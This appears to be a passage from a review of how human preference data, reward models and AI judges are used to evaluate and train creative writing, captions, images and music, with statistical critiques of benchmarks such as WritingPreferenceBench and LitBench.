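Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied individual experts instead of groups. Nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry had scored business proposals that AI systems wrote from patents. The scores covered six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The researchers then tried to make Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, reproduce each expert's scores exactly.

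Some experts were much easier to imitate than others. Without any information about the experts, the model matched one expert's scores 34 per cent of the time and another's only 2 per cent. Fine-tuning on a few of each expert's scores raised the average match from 16 to 33 per cent. The researchers also tried model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's weights. Editing with scored examples and a description of the expert's background gave an average match of 29 per cent.

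Lin and colleagues then added each expert's own account of how they assigned scores. Accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, stayed the same for one and rose for one. The average fall was about three percentage points, and the largest was 13. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also say the experts may have been rationalising earlier decisions, since they described their criteria after scoring the proposals.

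The result is suggestive but not strong. If adding the criteria made no difference, at least seven of the eight changes would still go in the same direction about 7 per cent of the time. The editing method was also designed mainly to correct facts, and a small model may make poor use of a long description that a larger one could follow. Business proposals also differ from art, since an expert can misjudge the size of a market but nobody can be wrong about enjoying a poem.

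Innovativeness, the quality closest to creativity, was the hardest to match, with an average accuracy of 4 per cent after editing. Random guessing would do better on an ordinary rating scale, so the model was probably using the wrong part of the scale for this quality. That would make exact matches rare even if the model ranked the proposals well. Preference learning needs only the ranking, so these figures may overstate how hard the experts' judgements are to learn.

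The study also has some direct evidence about changing standards, because experts rated some of the proposals again about three months after the original scoring. Only 37.5 per cent of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5 per cent rose by a point and 25 per cent fell by a point. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores this involved, but there may have been as few as eight, since every share is a multiple of one-eighth. A single later test also can't distinguish a changed standard from ordinary inconsistency. Because the scores moved in both directions rather than all shifting together, some preferences between closely matched proposals could have reversed.

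More labels help when the difference comes from random mistakes, and newer labels help when standards have changed. If the difference reflects lasting tastes, neither will remove it, and a developer has to decide whose taste the model should follow.

### Choosing the raters

The author-style results show how much can depend on that decision. Suppose a model is equally likely to write in the manner of the prompted AI excerpts or in that of the human ones, and a developer trains it on readers' choices with β at 0.1. The formula for a split vote then gives these results:

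| Source of the labels | Choices favouring the AI manner | AI manner after training |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 27% | 0.006% |
| Equal numbers from each group | 42% | 4% |
| The study's own mix, 14% from experts | 53% | 79% |
| General readers only | 57% | 95% |

The calculation treats many different pairs as one repeated choice, so it illustrates the pressure but doesn't forecast the result of a real training run. Still, the winning style changes once general readers supply more than about three-quarters of the labels. A developer who collects as many labels as possible at the lowest price could exceed that share without deciding to favour general readers, and this would not be apparent from the finished reward model.

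Choosing experts means adopting their conventions as well as their skill. One writer interviewed by Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" with the pressure towards sameness in American MFA programmes. Another noted that students often arrive having read the same books. Asking experts for their criteria and giving those to an AI judge may not avoid the problem, because the results from Lin and colleagues suggest that the criteria may leave out much of what guides the experts' choices.

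Developers could instead record who made each choice and train the model to write for different kinds of reader. Lin and colleagues similarly recommend evaluation systems that represent several expert views instead of a single standard. Training for different readers works only if the differences between them are stable enough to learn. The kappa of 0.08 is a reason for doubt, because "general reader" may be too broad a category to describe anyone's taste.

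Sometimes both groups prefer the same writing. Experts and general readers both preferred the fine-tuned excerpts, so under the same assumptions a model trained on either group's choices would write like those excerpts at least 95 per cent of the time. But the experts chose the human excerpt in 42 per cent of their comparisons, and a model trained on the experts' choices would write like the human excerpts only about 4 per cent of the time.

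## Held-out tests of reward models and AI judges

Once a developer has decided whose taste a model should follow, a held-out test can show whether the reward model has learned it. Researchers collect pairs of texts, record which text in each pair people preferred, and give the reward model or AI judge only the texts. The hit rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the preferred text.

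On 1,200 pairs, a model that guesses at random will score between about 47 and 53 per cent 19 times in 20. On 25 pairs, the range is about 32 to 68 per cent, so scores for small categories are unreliable.

### How WritingPreferenceBench chose its pairs

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to test taste separately from the ability to spot mistakes. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. Two creative-writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts. One prompt asks for a modern poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator, which no longer cools and is now used as a cupboard. Twenty models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, wrote five answers to each prompt.

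An automatic filter removed about 15 per cent of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the prompt. Eleven expert annotators then scored answers from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair of answers entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and it passed a check for confounding factors such as a large difference in length.

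The agreement rule is a weak filter, because when three people each choose between two texts, at least two always agree, even if they choose at random. The rule can exclude a pair only when annotators give both texts the same score, so the required gap in scores accounts for most of the filtering. The annotators had also completed eight hours of training and discussed their disagreements on practice examples, so their agreement partly reflects a shared rubric.

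Even after the check on length, the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer (962 and 792). The preferred texts also vary more in length, with a standard deviation of 1,802 words against 593. A model that always picked the longer text might beat chance, but the published results don't include this baseline.

Many of the texts, such as meeting minutes, product manuals and marketing emails, aren't creative writing in the usual sense. Functional and promotional writing make up about 39 per cent of the pairs, a figure calculated from the published percentages.

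### Results on WritingPreferenceBench

Ying and colleagues tested seven reward models and 14 AI judges. These are the reward models' hit rates:

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
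| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

Over both languages, the scalar models average 52.7 per cent, the AI judges 53.9 per cent, and the three generative reward models about 65 per cent. The two weaker generative models average 58 per cent. Ying and colleagues suggest that judging subjective quality may require written reasoning, but the figure they give for generative reward models, 81.8 per cent, is one model's score in one language. In English, the best scalar model did as well as the second-best generative one.

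The scalar average is doubtful too. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the other. Two models of different sizes and training would almost never match so closely, so the table probably contains a copying error. Without those two English scores, the scalar average rises to 54.7 per cent. AceMath is also a poor representative of the reward models used for writing, because it was built to score mathematical reasoning.

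A later test casts doubt on RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's top score. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports only 59.8 per cent for the model on the same benchmark. The paper's figure for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, 57.4 per cent, is close to that model's original English score, so a general difference in method is unlikely to explain the gap. The top model's original score for English scripts also looks wrong. The other reward models' results imply that there are 23 English script pairs, so 19 correct choices would give 82.6 per cent and 20 would give 87.0, but the published score is 85.9.

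If 59.8 per cent is right, the generative models' average lead over the scalar ones shrinks to four to six points. Reasoning before a verdict also doesn't guarantee a good result, as RRM-7B, another model that does this, scored 44.7 per cent in the later test.

Ying and colleagues also report "catastrophic" swings between genres, such as AceMath's 18.2 per cent on Chinese poetry. That score is two correct out of 11. A model that guessed would score at least that far from half, in either direction, about 7 per cent of the time. Skywork-Gemma's 81.8 per cent on the same poems is nine out of 11, equally far from half, so the two scores are weak evidence that either model is especially good or bad at judging poetry.

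### The comparison with RewardBench

RewardBench is a widely used test of reward models. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) describes its pairs as covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Ying and colleagues say reward models reach 95 per cent on it, and they conclude that current methods mainly teach models to detect errors. However, the 95 per cent isn't an average for the models they tested. They apply it to RewardBench's objective tasks in one passage and to safety in another.

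A fairer comparison uses the same model on both tests. *CDRRM* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B at 92.5 per cent on RewardBench. The model scored 53.1 per cent on the English writing pairs and 52.0 per cent on the Chinese ones, about 40 points lower.

The gap still has two possible causes. The model may be poor at recognising good writing, or the writing labels may be hard for anyone to predict. Suppose a model always knows which text most experts prefer. Its hit rate will still depend on how evenly experts divide and how many of them label each pair:

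| Experts preferring the more popular text | Hit rate with one expert per pair | Hit rate with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 95% | 95% | 99% |

Pairs with an unsafe or incorrect answer resemble the last row, so a score of 95 per cent is possible on them. If experts typically split 60–40 on the writing pairs, the best possible score would be 65 per cent. The required gap in scores makes such close splits less likely, but Ying and colleagues don't report how often a new expert would choose the same text as the label, so we can't tell how far 62 per cent is from the best possible score.

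In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, so the model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. Without that human comparison, 0.59 would look mediocre. The texts were research proposals, so the result may not hold for fiction.

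### Judges that score below chance

OpenAI's o3 picked the text that annotators preferred in 42.0 per cent of the 600 Chinese pairs. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on average, and would score as low as o3 less than once in 5,000 attempts. Always picking the text that o3 rejected would score 58 per cent. o3's choices therefore carry information about the annotators' preferences, but it tended to pick the text they liked less.

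The reversal is clearest in Chinese promotional writing, where all 14 judges scored below 50 per cent and o3 matched the annotators on only 33 of 118 pairs. The judges may all favour polished, conventional copy that the annotators marked down as predictable.

A flaw in the test could also contribute. Ying and colleagues don't describe presenting each pair in both orders to cancel position bias. If the preferred text appeared more often in the position a judge was biased against, the score would fall below 50 per cent even if the judge's preferences weren't reversed.

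Some newer models show a similar pattern outside fiction. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, five of 11 models' rankings of replies correlated negatively with people's preferences. Three of the correlations were clearly below zero, including GPT-5.4's at −0.135. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest correlation, at +0.339.

### LitBench and Reddit votes

Fein and colleagues built LitBench from a much larger supply of human judgements, the upvotes on Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum. It has 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing. The training stories date from before 2023 and the test stories from 2023 onwards, so the two sets don't overlap.

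Upvotes depend on exposure as well as quality. An earlier story has more time to collect them, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the later story won. They also required at least 10 upvotes for each story and a difference of at least 25 per cent. The longer story won in 65 per cent of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

These corrections made a difference. A small scalar model trained without the timing rule levelled off at 65 per cent on the test, even with about 395,000 training pairs. Another, trained with the timing rule but without the length correction, levelled off at 70 per cent and usually chose the longer story.

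The main results were:

| Model | Hit rate on LitBench |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B as an untrained judge | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 as an untrained judge | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an untrained judge | 73% |
| Trained scalar model | 78% |
| Generative model trained to answer only A or B | 78% |
| Generative model trained to reason first | 72% |

Fein and colleagues helped the untrained judges by trying several prompts on 500 training pairs and keeping the best. In some of those prompts, they asked directly which story would get more upvotes.

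The next experiment tested whether the trained scalar reward model's preferences carried over to new stories and readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. Forty-six crowdworkers then compared the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one, choosing the top story 57 per cent of the time and the bottom one 41 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

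This is only a modest success, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than most pairs. The crowdworkers may not have shared the Reddit users' taste, or the stories may have been too similar for readers to have firm preferences. We can't tell which explanation is right, because the test changed both the writers and the readers.

### Why the two tests disagree about architecture

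Generative reward models did better than scalar ones on WritingPreferenceBench, but a scalar model matched or beat them on LitBench. This is probably mainly because the models were trained differently. Fein and colleagues trained their LitBench models on earlier votes from the forum that supplied the test. For WritingPreferenceBench, Ying and colleagues tested existing reward models that had not learned from their annotators' choices. A scalar model that hasn't been trained on a group's taste may have little basis for predicting its choices, whereas a model that reasons can draw on what it learned about writing elsewhere.

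The size of the training effect supports this explanation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 58 per cent as an untrained judge, and a scalar model built on an 8B Llama scored 78 per cent after training. That 20-point gain is much larger than any difference between the trained architectures.

The tests also measure different preferences. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of LitBench's human-written stories and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. WritingPreferenceBench's annotators used a detailed rubric to judge AI-written texts ranging from poems to product reviews. A model could learn the preferences in one benchmark well and still fail to predict those in the other.

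Later results don't consistently favour either scalar or generative reward models. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested published reward models on LitBench. UltraRM-13B, an older scalar model, scored 69.8 per cent, and the generative RM-R1-14B scored 65.1 per cent. On a separate test of writing quality, both scored about 59 per cent. However, *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7 per cent on LitBench for a generative model that critiques the texts before comparing them, slightly above the best scalar result. Written reasoning therefore doesn't always lower accuracy, though it did in Fein and colleagues' experiment.

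A hit rate also doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound, because a generative model choosing between two verdicts can reach the right one with a poor argument. Li and colleagues compared models' critiques of general assistant replies with human critiques. When training rewarded only correct verdicts but kept some guidance from the human critiques, 26 per cent of the model's correct verdicts came with an unreliable critique. Rewarding the quality of the critique as well reduced this to 17 per cent. GPT-5.5 decided which critiques were reliable, so these figures depend on an AI judge.

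### Choosing the best of four stories

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by asking models to choose the best of four stories, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did best among the existing models, scoring 66.3 per cent over 1,133 sets. Several scalar models scored below 25 per cent, including InternLM2-20B-Reward at 21.3. *CDRRM* lists that model at 90.2 per cent on RewardBench, so the gap between general and literary tests also appears outside WritingPreferenceBench.

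The labels come partly from AI models. Four models first ranked the AI-written stories. When the models strongly disagreed, people ranked the stories themselves, and otherwise they checked the majority's ranking. An AI judge could therefore score higher by favoring the same stories as the four models, especially if the people checking the rankings were reluctant to change them.

Xia and colleagues also trained an 8B reward model on about 100,000 story pairs, and it scored 75.0 per cent. It did particularly well when the preferred story was written by a person and the others by AI, where existing models tended to favour the AI stories. But a model could succeed on those sets by recognising human prose, without judging its quality. The training data encouraged this shortcut, because for about 30,000 pairs the researchers assumed that a human original was better than an AI rewrite. They checked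 this assumption on only 20 samples.

### Newer judges and the order of the texts

In their June 2026 paper, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues tested newer judges on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They also counted how often a judge picked the same position both times, and therefore a different text.

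Each reversed verdict produces one hit and one miss, or half a hit on average. If we ignore ties and failed answers, this lets us calculate each judge's hit rate on the pairs where its verdict stayed the same:

| Judge | Overall hit rate | Verdicts that reversed | Hit rate on stable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 64% | 21% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 43% | 65% |
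| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 79% | 55% |

Similar overall scores can have different causes. Kimi-K2.6 was consistent, but its choices often differed from the experts'. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose by position in most pairs but agreed with the experts on 72 per cent of the rest. There were only about 100 of these remaining pairs, and they probably had the clearest differences, so the 72 per cent doesn't show that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best taste. Giving the judges written criteria raised GPT-5.2's overall score to 57 per cent but made little difference to the others' scores.

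A newer model's rubric scores can also conflict with its choices in pairwise comparisons. In *POLARIS* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's stories an average rubric score of 83.0 and GPT-5.4-mini's 74.9. When it compared the two models' stories in pairs, it chose Opus's only 9 per cent of the time. The researchers found a severe position bias in its comparisons and used Gemini 3 Flash for the pairwise judging instead.

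Scoring each story separately avoids order effects but can hide differences between stories. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) collected human and AI ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by AI models. Human readers found no significant difference in creativity between the two sets of stories. The AI judge gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity and the human stories an average of 4.90.

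On the human stories alone, the AI judge's rankings correlated with the readers' at 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's near-perfect scores varied little, which probably lowered these correlations and would make the scores of little use for choosing between two good stories.

The wording of the question also affects an AI judge's verdicts. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) asked small 7B models to compare stories with copies whose words were in random order. All the models reliably preferred the intact story when asked which was better. When asked which was more creative, no model with assistant training did so reliably, and one chose the scrambled copy 87 per cent of the time. Larger judges may not have this weakness, but researchers can use scrambled copies to test for it before they trust a judge's verdicts.

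### What a hit rate leaves out

A hit rate records only which of two scores is higher, but preference learning also uses the size of the gap. Suppose readers split 55–45 between two bear stories, and two reward models both score the more popular one higher. The first model puts the scores 0.2 points apart, which matches the split. The second puts them 2 points apart, which implies a split of 88–12, but it is credited with a hit just as the first is.

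The difference becomes much larger in training. With β at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the language model would again write the more popular story about 88 per cent of the time with the first gap. With the second, it would write the less popular one about once in 500 million attempts.

A reward model that narrowly favours the wrong side of a 51–49 split has made a trivial mistake, but an accuracy score counts it the same as choosing a story that 95 per cent of readers rejected. To tell these cases apart, a test needs enough votes on each pair to compare the predicted split with the real one. Three annotators are too few, and upvote totals don't show how many readers would have preferred the other story.

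A hit rate also measures agreement only with the people who supplied the labels. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), professional screenwriters labelled the 500 test pairs, so a high score would mean that a model had learned to predict screenwriters' judgements. In the author-imitation study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, a reward model that always picked the human excerpt over the prompted AI one would have a hit rate of 73 per cent on the experts' choices but 43 per cent on the general readers', which is below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

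## Mass ratings of captions, images and music

Most of the prose studies rely on a few dozen judges, or at most a few hundred. Cartoon captions have far more ratings, which help show which of those studies' problems came from having too few. Work on generated images and music adds evidence about how far the prose findings apply to other media.

### How the public ranks captions

Each week the *New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption, and readers submit about 7,000 captions. The public then rates the captions online as unfunny, somewhat funny or funny. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) released eight years of this data, with more than 250 million ratings of over 2.2 million captions.

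That averages about 114 ratings per caption, but the voting system distributes them very unevenly. It uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which concentrates on captions that could still be the funniest as votes come in. According to Zhang and colleagues, serious contenders receive 1,000 to 5,000 ratings, while captions unlikely to win receive fewer than 100.

Suppose the three answers count as 1, 2 and 3 points, and one caption's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7. The average has a margin of error of about 0.025 points with 3,000 ratings and 0.19 points with 50. The ranking is therefore precise near the top but rough further down, where chance may decide whether a caption finishes 1,000th or 1,300th.

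### Training models on the votes

Zhang and colleagues used the votes to train models to write captions, comparing supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO. They concluded that RLHF and DPO had clear limitations on this task. A shortage of votes can't be the main reason for these limitations, at least for the leading captions.

The measurement was imperfect, however, because GPT-4 models judged the captions. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult tests for language models, reports that GPT-4 Turbo chooses the funnier of two captions about 70 per cent of the time. A judge with that accuracy could miss small improvements. Faulty descriptions of the cartoons may also have held the models back. A later check of 379 machine-written descriptions found errors in 23.5 per cent of them. One described two tourists reading a map at the foot of a pyramid, but the cartoon showed a man selling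 hot dogs to a woman.

The captions were more varied after RLHF and DPO, although the theory predicts that heavy optimisation will reduce variety. This is an exception to the prediction, but a weak one, because irrelevant captions also add variety and the theory describes fully optimised models, which these may not have been.

Zhang and colleagues also compared captions by Claude with the ten highest-ranked human captions. An expert preferred Claude's captions only 1.6 per cent of the time, while crowd workers preferred them 35.4 per cent of the time. As with prose, the general public chose the AI's work far more often than the expert did, though here both favoured the human captions. The comparison put Claude at a disadvantage, because the public had picked the top ten from about 7,000 entries in a huge vote. A fairer test would let the model submit thousands of captions and have the public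 choose among those too.

### Predicting which caption the crowd prefers

Ranking captions has proved easier to teach than writing them. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022), a benchmark, asked models to pick a cartoon's caption from five options. The best model working from the image scored 62 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for people.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, then trained GPT-4o to predict the crowd's choice between two captions for the same cartoon. They used 5,580 pairs from 279 cartoons and tested the model on 100 others. In the easier pairs, one caption came from the crowd's top ten and the other from around 1,000th place. In the harder pairs, the captions ranked in the 30s and just over 300th. Five experts, including well-known cartoonists and editors, judged similar pairs from 50 of the contests:

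| Judge | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted only | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, trained on crowd rankings | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| The same, with written explanations of each joke | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average of the five experts | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

The best expert was Bob Mankoff, the former *New Yorker* cartoon editor who created the contest. Zhou and colleagues write in one place that their model beat the best expert, but Mankoff scored higher in their own figures. The model's small lead over the average expert could be due to chance, because there were so few pairs.

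Telling GPT-4o whose taste to imitate did little. The best of nine personas, a female lawyer, raised accuracy from 73.5 to 76.5 per cent on 200 pairs, a gain well within the margin of error. Asking the model to judge as Mankoff made no difference. Training on 5,580 pairs helped far more. That is a small dataset for the field, but each label summarised many votes, so it was much more reliable than the single choice that usually labels a preference pair. The model had also been trained on this crowd's votes, whereas the experts had to guess what strangers would find funny.

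Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, instead trained open models to work through what is odd about a cartoon and how a caption resolves it. On a test built from the contest's finalists, their largest model picked the better caption 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for OpenAI's o3. On the crowd-ranked pairs that Zhou and colleagues introduced, their model scored 62.6 per cent on the easier pairs and 50.9 per cent on the harder ones, which is no better than guessing, while o3 scored 69.1 and 54.6 per cent. The fine-tuned GPT-4o therefore still has the highest published scores of these systems on crowd rankings, but it had the advantage of corrected text descriptions, while o3 and the new model had to interpret the drawings. The general models in this comparison date from 2025, so the results are poor evidence about what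 the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

One expert from the research team scored 100 per cent on the test built from finalists, but only 60 and 40 per cent on the crowd-ranked pairs. Vural and colleagues attribute this to a difference between editorial judgement, which rewards originality and craft, and popular taste. This is plausible, but the expert answered only 15 questions of each kind, so the two lower scores represent nine and six correct answers. Someone who has followed the contest for years might also remember the finalists.

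Progress in writing captions is harder to measure against human work. *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) describes a method for generating captions. Twelve people rated its captions 3.51 out of 5 for funniness, compared with 3.11 for the best of six competing methods. We can't tell from those ratings whether the captions would beat the public's top ten.

### What image preference models reward

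Developers tune image generators with preference models, which are scalar reward models that score pictures instead of text. PickScore, a widely used example, was trained on people's choices between two generated pictures. Users were instructed to "Click the image you personally prefer."

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested which facial attributes are rewarded by models trained on human preferences. They used software to vary 40 attributes of 100 portraits, one attribute at a time, and scored the 16,000 resulting pictures. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with PickScore's scores (0.64), followed by youth (0.56) and an oval face (0.55). It also ranked first for three of the other four preference models. It was not among the top five attributes for CLIP, the image-and-text model that many of these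 scorers are built on, so the bias probably comes from the preference data.

A small study of human raters supports this. Forty-seven people ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when asked to judge image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so a high ranking might have influenced the rating. The edited portraits don't have this problem, because their attractiveness labels came from an existing dataset.

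Tuning a generator on these scores changes the people it draws. Mannering and colleagues trained one face generator with PickScore and another image model with HPSv2.1, a scorer based on people's rankings of generated pictures. Predicted attractiveness rose in both, and the faces became noticeably younger and more female. The bias can override the user's request. When the researchers asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another AI model estimated attractiveness, so the figures reflect the beauty standards in its training labels, but a change this large is unlikely to be a measurement error.

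Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found a similar narrowing of style. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary picture descriptions to ask for qualities that people usually mark down, such as gloom, blur or clashing colours. One rewritten prompt describes a barely visible red bus on a dim street that evokes loneliness. Even against that prompt, the preference model HPSv3 scored a conventional picture of the bus at 14.6 and the gloomy picture the user had requested at 11.9.

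The researchers also compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version tuned on PickScore. Switching from the ordinary prompts to the rewritten ones lowered the original model's conventional quality score by 5.2 points, but the tuned model's by only 2.8. The tuned model still followed the unusual prompts about as often as the original did, according to an AI judge whose verdicts agreed well with people's. Tuning seems to have made the pictures less ugly than requested without making the model ignore the request. A version of the Flux generator tuned on two signals, HPSv2.1 for general appeal and CLIP for fit with the prompt, did worse. In about 64 per cent of cases, its picture for the unusual prompt matched that prompt no better than its picture for the ordinary prompt did.

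A developer's choice of preference model affects the style of the images produced. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), which examines models that fill in missing parts of pictures, reports that training one of them on HPSv2 produced excessively bright, intricate and vivid images, whereas PickScore favoured dim light, simple compositions and muted colours. Both preference models learned from large collections of human choices.

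### A listening test with twelve music models

Music has much less preference data than cartoon captions. *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?* (2026) describes five public datasets that contain about 17,600 clips in total. One of the five comes from *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025).

Grötschla and colleagues compared music clips for 100 descriptions, each made of three tags for genre, instrument or mood. Each description had one clip from each of 12 music models and one human-made track from the MTG-Jamendo collection. Pairing all 13 clips gives 78 comparisons per description, or 7,800 in total. More than 2,500 people each answered three questions about which clip they preferred and three about which clip fitted the tags better.

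Three commercial systems, Suno v3.5, Suno v3 and Udio, beat the human-made tracks. Based on the published strengths and the Bradley–Terry formula, listeners would choose Suno v3.5 over Udio about 65 per cent of the time and over the weakest model about 93 per cent of the time.

The victory over human musicians was limited to ten-second instrumental clips, so nobody judged how a song develops or how well a singer performs. For longer tracks, the researchers used the ten seconds with the most energy, which may favor music that makes an immediate impression. The listeners were fluent English speakers aged 18 to 34 who used streaming services. The newest models tested date from 2024.

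The test ranks the models well, because each took part in about 1,200 preference comparisons. But it collected roughly one answer per pair, so it can't show whether listeners mildly prefer Suno's style or split into groups with strong opposing preferences. Listeners also had to choose a winner, even if they disliked both clips. Music Arena, a newer dataset, lets listeners declare a tie or mark both clips as bad.

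Automatic measures are a poor substitute for listeners' ratings of music. A common one, Fréchet Audio Distance, compares the statistical properties of generated music with those of a reference collection. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) describes its correlation with human preference as weak and dependent on which model analyses the sound. Most versions of the measure that Grötschla and colleagues tested ranked the music model Riffusion last, while listeners ranked it seventh of 12. The measure also gives its best score to music that matches the reference collection, so it can't give a higher score to music that listeners like better than the collection.

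### Whose average it is

More votes make an average more precise, but only for the group that votes. Another million votes from the people who rate *New Yorker* captions would provide no information about people who never visit the site. A large total can also hide how unevenly the votes are spread across sources. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including fiction, humour and mathematics. About 219 million of these are reactions to news organisations' tweets and 76 million are votes on jokes, so everything else makes up roughly 7 per cent.

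A precise average of votes may not match any voter's opinion, as with the mean score of a divided expert panel. Suppose voters score captions 1 for unfunny, 2 for somewhat funny and 3 for funny. If half of them find a pun funny and an absurd caption unfunny, and the other half feel the opposite, both captions average 2. A mild caption that nine voters in ten call somewhat funny, and the tenth calls funny, averages 2.1 and wins, although it is only the second choice of most voters. The bandit algorithm could make this split harder to see, because it would collect later votes on the mild caption and stop collecting them on the two that divided people.

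Having many raters helps with taste that people share but can't easily describe. Spangher and colleagues found that models trained directly on people's choices predicted preferences better in every field than models limited to written criteria and automatic checks. This advantage tended to be larger when more people had judged the work (a correlation of 0.46). The finding fits the caption results, where training on the crowd's rankings worked much better than describing the crowd in a prompt. But the analysis covers only shared preferences, and its equation includes personal taste in the same leftover term as random noise.

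Researchers would need to know which votes came from the same person to separate the two. Pooled totals can't show whether the people who liked one absurd caption also liked the next, so a model trained on those totals can't learn this.

Guo and colleagues object that image models tuned on pooled preferences serve an "imaginary, abstract person" instead of the actual user. They also tested a version of Flux that the company Krea had tuned to its own team's taste instead. It followed requests for unconventional pictures better than any other Flux model in the comparison. But Krea had started from a rawer version of Flux, so the starting point may explain the result as much as the decision to follow a particular group's taste.

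## Comparisons of training stages

Like Krea's image model, most released language models differ from their rivals in both their base model and their later training, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. Some developers, however, publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in its training. Researchers can give the same prompts to checkpoints that share a base model. If the answers are less varied at the first checkpoint after DPO than at the last one before it, the base model can't be the cause.

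Earlier studies compared fewer stages. In 2024, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF produced less varied outputs than supervised fine-tuning, according to the literature review in *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The review also says that *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) showed that base models outperform their aligned versions on tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't show which stage caused the change, and studies of individual stages reached different conclusions. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), one study of story generation found the steepest fall in diversity at DPO, while another, on reasoning tasks, attributed the fall to supervised fine-tuning.

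### How to measure variety

A count of different words is a poor measure of variety, because a model can tell the same story in new words. Researchers therefore compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model called an encoder produces from each text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. For 16 stories written from one prompt, the average distance over all 120 pairs is 0 if the stories are identical and close to 1 if they are unrelated.

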